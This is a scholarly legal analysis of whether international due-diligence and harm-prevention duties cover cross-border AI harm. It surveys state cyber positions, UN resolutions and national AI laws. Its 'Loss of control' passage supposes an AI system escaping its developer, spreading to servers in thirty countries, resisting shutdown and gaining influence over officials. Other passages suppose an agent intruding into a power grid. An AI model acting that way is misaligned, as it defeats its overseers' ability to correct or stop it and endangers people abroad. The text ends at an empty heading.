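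The requirement therefore has two possible readings. On a strict reading, which follows the weapons passage, the activity must be physically dangerous in itself. Training a model would then almost never qualify, since the danger comes from what the model can do and not from the data centre's heat or electricity. On a looser reading, which follows the wording of article 1, the activity need only have physical effects abroad that cause the harm. The looser reading fits the Commission's purpose better, because a blackout caused by software has little in common with a change in interest rates. But a government resisting a claim about AI would have a serious argument based on the weapons passage.

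The limit to physical harm was also a decision about the scope of the Commission's project, not a finding that custom stops there. Penelope Ridings, who now leads the Commission's work on due diligence, recounts in *La diligence due en droit international* (2024) that the topic's first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, had meant to cover all activities in a state's territory that cause loss or injury elsewhere, until the Commission confined the work to the physical environment. In a 1983 report that Pemmaraju quotes, Quentin-Baxter drew a broad rule from state practice: a state where a danger arises "owes other States a duty to contain that danger". He also acknowledged that some people saw no rule in that practice. The articles are therefore not evidence that custom either includes or excludes non-physical harm.

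### Five kinds of AI harm

An epidemic that crosses a border harms people physically, and even a small chance of a very bad one would meet the definition of risk. But a model that explains how to make a virus more dangerous supplies only information, and somebody still has to do the laboratory work and release the virus. The weapons example counts against covering this kind of help, because the Commission did not treat later deliberate use as a consequence of keeping the weapons. The best reply is that access to a stockpile is restricted, while anyone can use a public model, so its developer can foresee that some users will try to misuse it. This argument is reasonable, but the commentary doesn't make it. If a company connects a model to an automated laboratory and a virus leaks by accident, the articles apply whether or not they cover deliberate misuse, as they would to any other laboratory.

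**An attack on a power grid.** When a cyberattack cuts off a country's electricity, water pumps stop, food spoils and hospital patients may die. These are physical effects on people and property, so the attack meets the looser reading, but it fails the strict one because malicious code has no dangerous physical quality of its own. It also matters whether somebody ordered the attack. If a criminal used a model to carry it out, the weapons example is again an obstacle. If an AI agent broke into the grid during a test that its developer had set up badly, the event looks more like an explosion in storage.

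**An intrusion that only copies data.** This falls outside the articles on either reading, because the files are still there and the machines still work. The damage may be enormous, for instance if the files identify a government's informants, but it comes from someone learning what the files contain.

**Mass persuasion in a foreign election.** If an AI system sends millions of tailored messages to another country's voters, any harm comes from changing their minds. That is close to the social and economic harm the Commission meant to leave out, although it was thinking of government policies, not private campaigns. It may also be impossible to measure how many votes the messages changed.

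The Corfu Channel duty has no physical test, so it could in principle cover both stolen data and election campaigns. It is also the more natural basis for a complaint about a deliberate attack on a grid, if the host government knew of the attack. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) briefing *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) derives two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of a potential harm to another state's rights, and there must be a real possibility that reasonable action would prevent or reduce it. Ridings points out that the word "knowingly" in the English text of the judgment has no equivalent in the French. This may help a state argue that a host government should have known of the harm, though the judges took care to establish that Albania must have known about the mines.

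The complaining state must also identify a right that was infringed. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings 2025) lists which rights trigger the duty as an open question. For copied data, the obvious right is sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether remote spying violates it. For elections, it is the right to be free from outside intervention. Intervention normally involves coercion, however, and persuasion leaves voters free to decide. A campaign that posed as the election authority and gave voters the wrong polling date would therefore be a stronger case than one that argued for a candidate.

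**Loss of control.** A system might copy itself out of its developer's data centre, run on servers in thirty countries and resist attempts to shut it down. The articles fit this case better than they fit misuse in one respect, because the danger comes from the system's own properties, as it does with unstable explosives, rather than from someone's decision to use it for harm. But these properties are not physical, so the strict reading still excludes the case.

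On the looser reading, whether the articles apply to a system that escapes depends on what a properly informed observer could foresee beforehand. If the observer could foresee a physical disaster as one possible result, the state has to take precautions from the start, even if the system never shuts down factories and only makes money and gains influence over officials.

The Corfu Channel duty is weak when an AI system escapes, which may be the case with the highest stakes. Before the escape, nobody is using the state's territory against anyone. Afterwards, the government where the system started may know what is happening but be unable to stop it. No court has decided whether a system without a human user can commit "acts contrary to the rights of other States". If it can, the duty would still require each of the other governments to shut down any copies on its own territory that it knew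 about and was able to stop.

### The comparison with pandemics

After COVID-19, some lawyers argued that the rules on cross-border harm should govern how states prevent epidemics. Ridings cites an article by Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias on states' due diligence duties in that pandemic. The argument has considerable merit. A virus physically crosses a border, as smoke does, even if travellers carry it. The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, already require states to watch for outbreaks and to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. These requirements look much like the duty in environmental law to assess risks and warn neighbours.

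Even so, supporters of the argument mostly describe a customary rule on pandemics as emerging. There is plenty of state practice, but it is hard to prove that states believe custom requires it. A government that reports an outbreak may only be carrying out the treaty, and one that imposes a quarantine is usually protecting its own population. The case is harder to make for AI, because the physical link is weaker, no comparable treaty is in force and there is far less practice. If lawyers can't yet show that the prevention duty covers pandemics as settled custom, a claim that it already covers AI will have to depend on the general principle behind the duty, with little support from AI practice.

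### The Institute of International Law's 2025 resolution

In August 2025, about a month after the ICJ's climate opinion, the Institute of International Law, a private association of international lawyers, adopted a resolution in Rabat titled *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). The resolution extends the duty of prevention to the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. The 2001 articles mostly left these areas out, although the Institute of International Law (2023) noted during its preparatory work that the articles do protect other states' ships and platforms on the high seas.

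The resolution repeats the Commission's formula of a low probability of disastrous harm and adds long-term impacts. It requires an assessment whenever there are "plausible indications" of harm, and precautionary measures where the harm may be serious or irreversible. It also classifies the duties as obligations erga omnes. Jutta Brunnée, who drew a similar conclusion from the climate opinion, was one of the two rapporteurs.

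None of this extends to AI in general. The Institute of International Law defined the environment as natural elements such as water, air, soil, animals and plants. An AI system that damaged a fishery on the high seas might be covered, but one that cut off traffic through an undersea cable would not. The resolution is scholarship, not state practice, and the Institute stressed the need for progressive development as well as clarification. It is useful mainly as evidence that leading lawyers consider the formula for unlikely disasters sound enough to repeat after more than two decades.

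### The Commission's new work on due diligence

The Commission may eventually go beyond physical harm. In 2024 it added due diligence to its long-term programme, based on an outline by Ridings. She lists the development of artificial intelligence, space law and global health as new fields where due diligence is relevant, but does not discuss AI further. She argues that due diligence extends beyond the environment because the ICJ has traced the prevention duty to the diligence a state must show in its territory, and because courts have also applied due diligence to the protection of embassies.

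The Commission took up the topic in May 2025 and made Ridings Special Rapporteur. The General Assembly took note of the decision that December, according to the International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2026). Her first report reviewed the history of due diligence and the questions to examine, and members debated it at the session that ended in July 2026. The International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026) mentions no draft provisions on the topic, so states have nothing yet to accept or reject. The General Assembly recommended that debate on the Commission's annual report begin on 26 October 2026, according to the UN Sixth Committee.

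Commission members are still discussing how the no-harm rule, the prevention duty and due diligence relate to one another. Lawyers often use "no-harm rule" and "prevention duty" interchangeably. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, suggested that his fellow members could separate them. The no-harm rule would be the broad foundation, the prevention duty its detailed version for the environment, and due diligence the standard for judging whether a state has complied. Under this scheme, a state complaining about AI could invoke the no-harm rule, but it could not assume that the environmental details, such as the threshold of significant harm and the duty to carry out an impact assessment, also applied.

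Oyarzábal also warned against reducing due diligence to what the 2001 articles already contain. He reported that several states in the climate proceedings had argued for a broader duty that extends beyond environmental harm and has no threshold of significance. Those arguments are some evidence of opinio juris, although the states made them in a case about greenhouse gases and may not have had software in mind. He was equally wary of applying rules from environmental law to every field. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had tried to find common elements across fields, but its study group ended because it lacked a workable method.

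Ridings finds support in state practice for treating the Corfu Channel duty as an obligation separate from the prevention duty. She says it has had a revival in this form, mainly in government statements about cyberspace.

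## Government statements on due diligence in cyberspace

Cyberspace is the best available test of whether the Corfu Channel duty and the prevention duty extend to digital activity, because governments have argued about due diligence there for a decade. It also resembles AI in that private parties often do the harm, there may be no physical damage, and a government may know little about what computers on its territory are doing. Sixteen states have said that international law already obliges states to act against harmful cyber operations from their territory. Five others, including the United States, have denied or doubted this.

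### Norm 13(c) and the word "should"

In 2015 a UN Group of Governmental Experts from about two dozen countries, working by consensus, listed norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Under norm 13(c), states "should not knowingly allow" anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information and communications technology. The UN General Assembly endorsed the report by consensus.

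The norm closely follows the Corfu Channel judgment, with two changes. The ICJ had described an obligation, while the experts wrote "should" and labelled the norm voluntary and non-binding. They also replaced the ICJ's reference to acts contrary to the rights of other states, which a criminal gang can commit, with a reference to internationally wrongful acts, which generally only states can commit. The new wording therefore applies poorly to private hackers, and would apply even less well to an AI agent acting without human direction.

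A second consensus report, in 2021, explained that under the norm a state should take feasible steps to detect, investigate and address a wrongful cyber operation coming from or passing through its territory if it knows of the operation or another state notifies it in good faith. UNIDIR notes that the state doesn't have to monitor everything on its networks. The experts, who came from states including all five permanent members of the Security Council, again kept the norm out of their section on binding law.

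According to Kenny (2023), a critic of the claim that a binding duty exists, a separate UN working group open to every member state could not agree in 2021 to mention due diligence, even in non-binding terms. A reference to it in the first draft ended up in the chair's summary of contested issues. A later working group finished in July 2025. In a UN meeting transcript, a speaker regretted that this group's final report did not fully reflect the legal positions states had published.

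Kenny concludes from these reports that states clearly do not consider themselves bound. The British government draws a similar inference. But the 2021 report also says that norms and existing international law "sit alongside each other", so both can cover the same conduct. Canada says in a footnote to its position that the voluntary label does not rule out a binding customary duty, and that it is still studying the question.

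The 2021 experts' own governments disagreed on whether due diligence is a legal requirement. The UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) collects legal views from states that took part in the group. Estonia, Norway and Romania describe due diligence as a legal requirement, while the United States says it has not found the evidence for one. The word "should" therefore shows that the experts could not reach consensus on a binding duty, not that they agreed no such duty exists.

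### Which states accept a binding duty

Most of the national texts appear in CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, part of an online legal toolkit from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Tallinn. It reproduces passages from 24 states and the African Union, and quotes Finland in a note. Kenny supplies Argentina's statement. Going by their own wording, these 26 states divide as follows.

| Position on a binding duty in cyberspace | States |
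|---|---|
| Accept it (16) | Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Deny or doubt it (5) | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
| Leave its legal status open (5) | Australia, Canada, China, Poland, Singapore |

The count of sixteen supporting governments is fairly reliable, because Kenny lists fourteen of them as supporters even though he thinks these governments have misread the law. The other two are Finland, which told a UN meeting in 2020 that states have a due diligence obligation, and Austria, which published its paper after Kenny's article. France, Norway, Switzerland and Costa Rica expressly call the duty customary. Most of the others derive it from sovereignty or cite Corfu Channel.

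The classification of some states is debatable. Japan says that states have a due diligence obligation "under international law", though Kenny finds its position somewhat ambiguous. The Czech Republic wrote cautiously in 2024 that due diligence "may be considered an obligation in its own right", but added that it would treat a manifest violation as an internationally wrongful act. CCDCOE counts Australia as a supporter. Australia refers to the "responsibilities" that come with sovereignty, but says only that a state aware of a wrongful operation "should" take reasonable steps. Poland also writes "should", and Singapore asks for more clarity about the practical applications of due diligence, "if any".

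In 2020, New Zealand was "not yet convinced" that a cyber-specific due diligence obligation had formed. That position may be out of date, because New Zealand published a new statement in 2025 with expanded commentary on due diligence, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. South Korea and Thailand published positions around the same time.

*'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) also counts South Korea, the Dominican Republic, Chile, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana and Peru as supporters. For the last five, it relies on a report that the legal scholar Duncan Hollis wrote for the Organization of American States. But Kenny cites Hollis's work to show that states in the region disagree about whether due diligence and other legal regimes apply to cyber operations at all. It is safer to leave these states out of the count until each has made a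 clear statement of its own.

Fourteen of the sixteen supporters are European, which makes a general practice harder to prove. The African Union's common position of January 2024 helps considerably, because none of the sixteen is African and the union has 55 member states. It affirms that "every State is under an obligation" of the kind recognised in Corfu Channel, and applies that obligation to cyberspace. Under the position, a state must act, as far as its capacity allows, against a wrongful operation that it knows or should have known about. A regional text is weaker evidence than 55 separate statements would be, because some members may never have examined the point themselves, but this one presents the duty as existing law and uses mandatory language.

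The European Union's common position is harder to count. ComplexDiscovery reports that in November 2024 the Council of the EU adopted a declaration, on behalf of the union and its member states, on how international law applies to cyberspace. Twelve of the sixteen supporters are EU members that had already taken their own positions on due diligence. A general declaration is not enough reason to add the other fifteen EU members to the count.

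Most governments have not published their own views on international law in cyberspace. The Republic of Agora (2025) put the number that have at 32, out of 193 UN members. A handbook for governments, described in HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE publish cyber law handbook*, warns that others may take a state's silence as acquiescence. But a foreign ministry has little reason to protest against another government's position paper, so its silence is weak evidence of acquiescence.

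A state can also support diligence without accepting a legal duty. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey are the NATO members with no published position, according to ComplexDiscovery. All five backed an EU declaration in April 2020 that called on every country to exercise due diligence against cyberattacks during the pandemic. But the declaration called for action "consistent with international law", as Kenny points out, and did not say the law required it.

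### What the supporters disagree about

The sixteen supporters describe slightly different duties. Austria, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland say the duty applies when a state should have known of an operation, even if it did not. Ireland accepts this in principle but thinks states have no shared understanding of when it is enough that a state should have known. New Zealand said in 2020 that any binding duty should require actual knowledge. This difference could determine the outcome of a case against a government that never asked what its AI laboratories were doing.

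Governments also differ on how serious the harm must be. The Netherlands, Norway, Ireland and Romania require serious adverse consequences, while Denmark requires significant harm. Several say that the harm need not be physical. The Czech Republic gives the example of interference with critical infrastructure, and the Dutch government says it is "clear" that physical damage isn't necessary. These statements are useful evidence on non-physical harm from AI, since the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention cover only physical consequences.

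A duty to act before an operation begins has much less support. Norway says there is currently no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations. Ireland would require preventive steps if a state knew of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intended a harmful operation. Austria and Costa Rica expect states to have basic protective capacity in place beforehand. Nearly all the supporters of due diligence agree that it is a duty of conduct, not of result.

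Nearly all these statements concern the Corfu Channel duty. Costa Rica is the clear exception, because it also invokes the prevention duty, says that this duty applies whether or not the activity is lawful, and extends it to non-physical harm such as disinformation. Norway comes close, because it bases its position partly on the risk of harm from hazardous activities, "regardless of the nature of the activity". The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers took a similar approach in 2011, when it recommended that states take reasonable measures to prevent significant cross-border disruption of the internet's infrastructure. These examples are too few to show that states generally accept the prevention duty for digital harm.

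### The United States, China and persistent objection

The United States said in 2021 that it "has not identified the State practice and opinio juris" that would make due diligence a general obligation under international law. This goes further than Britain, which doubts only that there is a specific rule for cyberspace. But the United States added that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it, without explaining whether "must" describes a legal duty or good policy. If it describes a legal duty, the United States disagrees with the sixteen supporters mainly about knowledge, since it would require a state to act once another state has notified it, but not merely because it should have known. If it describes good policy, they disagree about whether a legal duty exists at all.

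China's 2021 paper on sovereignty in cyberspace says that no state "shall knowingly allow" others to use its territory for cyber activities that undermine "national security or interests". Kenny groups China with the states that use non-mandatory language, which is hard to reconcile with "shall". Still, the paper does not present this as a customary duty, and it protects a state's interests, which are much wider than the rights protected by the ICJ's wording and could include keeping foreign criticism out. Kenny notes that China and Russia appeal to sovereignty to justify restrictions on speech online. The paper makes it hard for China to argue that it owes other states no diligence at all, but it is poor evidence that China accepts the Corfu Channel duty in its usual form.

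Among other states with significant AI industries, France, Germany and Japan accept the duty, the United Kingdom and Israel doubt or deny it, and Canada has not decided. Russia has questioned whether existing law extends automatically to cyber operations and has called for a treaty. Kenny says that the states with the most advanced cyber capabilities do not recognise a binding duty. This seems too broad, because he also says that France and the Netherlands carry out offensive cyber operations, and both recognise it. But the two main AI host states do not clearly accept the duty, which weakens any claim that state practice is general.

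None of the states that doubt the duty has yet done enough to qualify as a persistent objector. Argentina comes closest. It flatly told the UN working group in 2020 that international law contains no obligation of due diligence in cybersecurity, but one statement is hardly persistent objection. Israel says the norm is not binding "at this point in time", the United Kingdom says there is "not yet" enough practice, and the United States refers to what the law "currently" requires. These governments are assessing the evidence for a rule, not refusing to be bound if one forms.

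Even if denying a rule is the normal way to object to it, as a government lawyer could argue, the objection would be in time only for a new rule about cyberspace. If the relevant rule is the one the ICJ applied in 1949, in a case the United Kingdom won, the objections came about seventy years late. They are also mostly about cyberspace, so they would not automatically cover AI activity outside it.

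### The Tallinn Manual

Much of the scholarly argument concerns the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 book in which experts convened by CCDCOE restated the law on cyber operations as a set of rules. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for those states. Rule 7 covers the measures a state must take. The experts thought the duty applies only to operations under way or, at most, imminent, and they rejected a general duty to prevent future ones.

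The Manual counts only as scholarship when used as evidence of custom, and Kenny has good reasons to be wary of it. The first edition, in 2013, recorded significant disagreement among the experts about due diligence. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, wrote in 2015 that states opposed a binding duty, and he urged them to reconsider. In 2017, the second edition presented the duty as existing law. Kenny finds no change in state positions in between that would explain this.

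Governments later adopted some of the Manual's language, which matters more than the Manual itself. The requirement of serious adverse consequences does not come from Corfu Channel. Coco and de Souza Dias think the experts borrowed it from the prevention duty and merged two separate rules. Several states have since adopted the requirement in their official positions, so a complaining state would find it hard to ignore.

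### Two readings of the same evidence

Coco and de Souza Dias argue that due diligence is a standard of care found in many different rules, and that lawyers have spent too long asking whether a rule called "cyber due diligence" exists. They identify four sets of duties that already require states to take care in cyberspace: the Corfu Channel duty, the prevention duty, duties to protect human rights, and duties under the law of armed conflict. The first two follow from sovereignty and apply to every kind of activity unless states have agreed on an exception. Coco and de Souza Dias find no such exception for cyberspace, and note that states have repeatedly affirmed that international law applies there.

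Kenny agrees that due diligence is a standard and not a free-standing duty, but he denies that the Corfu Channel and prevention duties are general rules that can supply the missing obligation. He argues that Albania had to warn the British ships because they had a right of innocent passage through its waters, and that the prevention duty belongs to environmental law. He also relies on the ICJ's 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, in which the Court said it was not laying down general law for every duty to prevent something. He concludes that a rule for cyberspace would need its own state practice and opinio juris, and he finds too little of either. He knows of no case in which a state acted against a cyber operation because it thought the law required it to.

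Coco and de Souza Dias disagree with Kenny because they assume that a general rule doesn't need fresh proof for each new technology, so anyone who wants an exception must prove it. Kenny thinks this assumption takes the consent of states for granted. He points out that the UN experts acknowledged the "unique attributes" of information technology and said states might develop additional norms for it.

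Kenny's reading of Corfu Channel is hard to reconcile with the judgment. The ICJ based Albania's obligation to warn on several principles, and it listed "every State's obligation" concerning its territory separately from the freedom of maritime communication. The 2007 judgment also gives his reading little support, because the Court was comparing the content of different duties to prevent, and it later used the same judgment to explain due diligence in its climate opinion.

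Kenny is more convincing about the prevention duty. He asks why nobody thinks that a state breaches international law when it fails to stop its banks from collapsing, even if the collapse sets off a global financial crisis. This is easy to explain under the Corfu Channel duty, because a bank failure does not by itself violate another state's rights. But a prevention duty covering every kind of significant harm would seem to include it. Coco and de Souza Dias say the duty extends to non-physical harm, including substantial financial loss. They cite the International Law Commission's articles to show that the duty protects people and property, but those articles cover only physical consequences.

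The Corfu Channel duty concerns what a state lets others do from its territory, not what its own agencies do. The cyber operations that the United States, the United Kingdom and others openly run on foreign systems are therefore weaker evidence against a duty of diligence than Kenny suggests. They do show that some governments do not think every intrusion violates the target's rights, and New Zealand says so expressly in its 2025 statement, according to CADE. A narrower view of those rights would also narrow the protection the duty gives.

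Kenny also suggests that scholars influenced the governments that accept a binding duty. They may have, but opinio juris depends on what states accept as law, wherever they got the idea. His better point is that a government may describe a duty as existing law to help create it.

Most of the supporting governments agree with Coco and de Souza Dias that an existing rule can apply to a new activity without requiring practice specific to cyberspace. Sweden says that the well-established rule "also applies to cyber operations", Costa Rica that it applies online as it does offline, and Finland that it holds "whether using ICTs or otherwise". The United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand ask for cyber-specific proof. The supporters seem to have the better argument on the Corfu Channel duty, but the disagreement is too wide to call the matter settled.

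### What carries over to AI

The cyber positions apply with little change when an AI system acts through networks. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign ministry's servers is carrying out a cyber operation, and none of the sixteen states that support the duty limits it to operations in which a person types the commands. The Dutch government says that it could ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack, wherever the attacker is and whether or not a state is responsible. Norway's position also covers people who use a country's infrastructure remotely. A state whose data centre runs the agent would therefore have to act once it knew about the operation, even if the developer and the customer were both abroad. If someone downloads a model and runs it in a second country, the duty falls mainly on that country, and the state where the developer trained the model may owe nothing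 under this rule.

An AI agent that no human directed is a harder case. For private hackers, the *Tallinn Manual* asks whether the conduct would have been unlawful if the host state had done it itself. That test doesn't depend on who or what the actor is, so it could also cover an autonomous agent. The governments' statements on due diligence do not address this question.

These statements do not cover AI harm that does not pass through a network. If a model helps someone make a pathogen and that person releases it by hand, no cyber operation has taken place. The supporters' reasoning still applies to such harm. A government that applied a 1949 rule about mines to computers, without asking for computer-specific custom, has little basis for demanding AI-specific custom before it applies the same rule to AI. But this reasoning supports only the Corfu Channel duty, which training a model does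 not normally trigger. A state complaining about training would need the prevention duty, and almost its only support from the cyber debate comes from Costa Rica and perhaps Norway.

Israel's objection may strengthen the case for a duty on AI training. Israel argued that due diligence suits environmental law because a state usually controls or oversees the harmful activity, such as a polluting power plant, while cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. In this respect, a large training run is much closer to the power plant, because few companies can afford one and it takes place in a big, fixed facility that a government can find and inspect. The supporters' reluctance to require monitoring is also less of an obstacle here, since a state could inspect a few data centres without watching everyone's internet traffic.

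## What governments have declared, agreed and enacted on AI

Since 2023 governments have adopted UN resolutions, summit declarations and national laws on AI, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a new dialogue about its risks. In nearly all these texts, governments promise or encourage something without saying that international law already requires it. This seriously weakens the claim that a new customary rule on AI has formed. It matters less for the argument that the Corfu Channel duty and the prevention duty already cover AI, since an existing rule doesn't necessarily need new proof for each new technology.

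### Resolutions of the UN General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to the record of *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The United States proposed it, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, as DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reports. Both main host states therefore backed the text, so any statement in it about legal duty would carry real weight. DW describes the vote as unanimous, but adoption without a vote means only that no state asked for one, and a government that went along for political reasons did not have to say so.

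The UN General Assembly's resolution covers only civilian AI and opens by reaffirming international law in general. In its strongest passage, the Assembly emphasised that states must respect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. It then called on states and other stakeholders, as quoted by IISD, "to refrain from or cease the use" of systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Human rights law already binds states, so the Assembly was restating an existing duty.

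Still, this passage helps a neighbouring state very little. It concerns people's rights, and a government owes human rights duties mainly to people in its own territory or under its control. The call to stop covers using a system but not training one. It also addresses companies, which human rights treaties do not bind directly, so it reads more like an appeal than a statement of law. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the American ambassador to the UN, told the Assembly that its members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence". Her slogan is weak evidence, but she presented the resolution as a choice and a first step.

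In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a second resolution, 78/311, sponsored by China, on helping developing countries build up their AI capabilities. It reaffirmed the March resolution and a series of development texts, but its topic left little room to address what one state owes another when a model causes harm.

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. States said that the Compact rests on international law, including human rights law, and wrote most of it as political commitments, using the phrase "we commit". The "human rights due diligence" it mentions means checking how a technology affects people's rights, which is different from due diligence as the standard for what a state owes its neighbours.

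The Compact also led to two new bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue among governments. The Assembly set out their terms on 26 August 2025, again without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve for three years and write assessments of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, as Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* explains. In the dialogue, governments and others discuss cooperation and share best practices. Neither body can bind a state. A late draft, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), limited both bodies to the non-military domain.

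In *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), Spain's Foreign Ministry interprets the consensus as a commitment to work together around "shared principles" for responsible AI. Even this favourable reading describes principles that states want to promote rather than law they think they must obey.

The scientific panel could matter more as a source of evidence about risk. In its climate opinion, the ICJ relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for evidence that the risk was real, and AI has had no equivalent. If the new panel found that a certain kind of model could cause a disaster in several countries, a government that hosted such a model would find it hard to claim it had not been warned. But the panel would need time to gain the climate panel's authority. Governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, which makes the findings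 difficult for them to disown, while the AI panel's members serve in a personal capacity.

Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, is the closest the UN General Assembly has come to saying that existing law covers AI development. It affirms that international law applies to "matters governed by it" at every stage of the life cycle of military AI, including design and development, so states can't easily argue that the law applies only once they deploy a system. But the resolution leaves open which matters international law governs. It names the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, and does not mention the no-harm rule.

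### Summit declarations

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that many AI risks are inherently international. The United States and China both joined. The signatories resolved to work together and said that companies and others who develop frontier systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They did not say what a state owes other states if a developer on its territory falls short.

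At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. They gave as examples models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. The legal sources they cited were the weapons conventions, a Security Council resolution and human rights law. Sixteen companies also made voluntary safety commitments at the summit, but these are not state practice.

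About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Signing would have created no legal obligation because the statement was not binding, so the two governments' decision not to sign does not show that they reject a duty to prevent harm. However, the statement is weak evidence that states generally accept such a duty, since the United States, the most important host of AI development, did not sign it.

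The declarations are more useful on the factual question of whether harm was foreseeable. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, risk depends on what a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen. A government that joined the Bletchley Declaration would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen catastrophic harm from frontier models, although it could still argue that the danger of a particular model was unforeseeable.

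### A direct statement by a government

The best evidence of opinio juris would be a government's explicit statement that the prevention duty or the Corfu Channel duty applies to AI. None of the UN and summit texts above contains such a statement, but individual governments may have made one in UN debates or in their own position papers. They had an obvious opportunity in autumn 2026, when the International Law Commission's annual report came before the General Assembly's legal committee, because the Commission's new project on due diligence could well cover AI.

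A few such statements would not establish a general rule. Sixteen governments have made them about cyberspace, and the law there remains disputed. They would still be more useful than another consensus resolution, because other states could demand that a government follow its own account of what the law requires.

The Netherlands accepts due diligence as a binding duty in cyberspace, which makes it a natural candidate to extend that duty to AI. In November 2026 it issued a joint statement with China that dealt partly with AI. According to UDN's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI*, the two countries recognised a need for international cooperation on AI's opportunities and risks, and supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI with a role for the UN. Recognising this need does not amount to accepting a legal duty. But a joint text contains only what both sides will sign, so we can infer little from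 it about whether the Dutch would extend their view of cyberspace to AI in general.

### National laws

National laws support a customary duty towards other states only if they protect people abroad, and they are evidence of opinio juris only if the lawmakers thought international law required them.

**The European Union.** Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information from a developer, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks".

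The AI Act defines those risks by their impact on the EU market and requires developers to address them at Union level. People elsewhere benefit incidentally, because a developer that makes a model safer for Europeans usually makes it safer for everyone. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It also generally does not cover a model that a European company trains at home and releases only outside the EU, even though this is the case in which a foreign country would need the host state's protection.

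The EU based its AI Act mainly on its power to regulate its internal market, not on a duty to other countries. The Act applies to American and Chinese developers that sell models in Europe, so it is better evidence of how governments protect themselves from foreign AI than of what they think they owe foreigners.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects foreigners better. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Catastrophic risks include the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition does not require the victims to live in California, and it covers developing and storing a model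 as well as releasing it.

California's frontier-AI law does not require anyone to warn a foreign government. The state's lawmakers justified it on grounds of public safety, transparency and innovation, and did not claim that California owed other countries such a law. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

A law passed by an American state counts as the practice of the United States. But the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions allow a country's practice to carry less weight when its organs act inconsistently, and the federal government has taken a very different approach to AI from California's. The federal government also speaks for the country on what international law requires.

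**The White House accord.** In September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). That phrase suggests moral conviction rather than opinio juris, the belief that an act is legally required, and moral conviction alone does not contribute to a customary rule. The president's signature counts as state practice, unlike the companies' signatures, but it shows a government choosing a voluntary commitment over a legal rule.

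Federal officials act much more firmly when the aim is to stay ahead of China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither measure protects other countries from American models. But the duty to prevent cross-border harm applies to activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, and a government that claims this much power over its AI industry could hardly argue that it lacks control.

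**China.** China regulated generative AI early and in some detail, but its 2023 interim measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model, or sell access to it only abroad, without coming under these measures. Other Chinese rules may still apply, but the 2023 measures are not evidence that China accepts a duty to protect foreigners.

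These laws help show what care a government can realistically take, which bears on the standard of due diligence, but they are weak evidence that governments owe that care to one another.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

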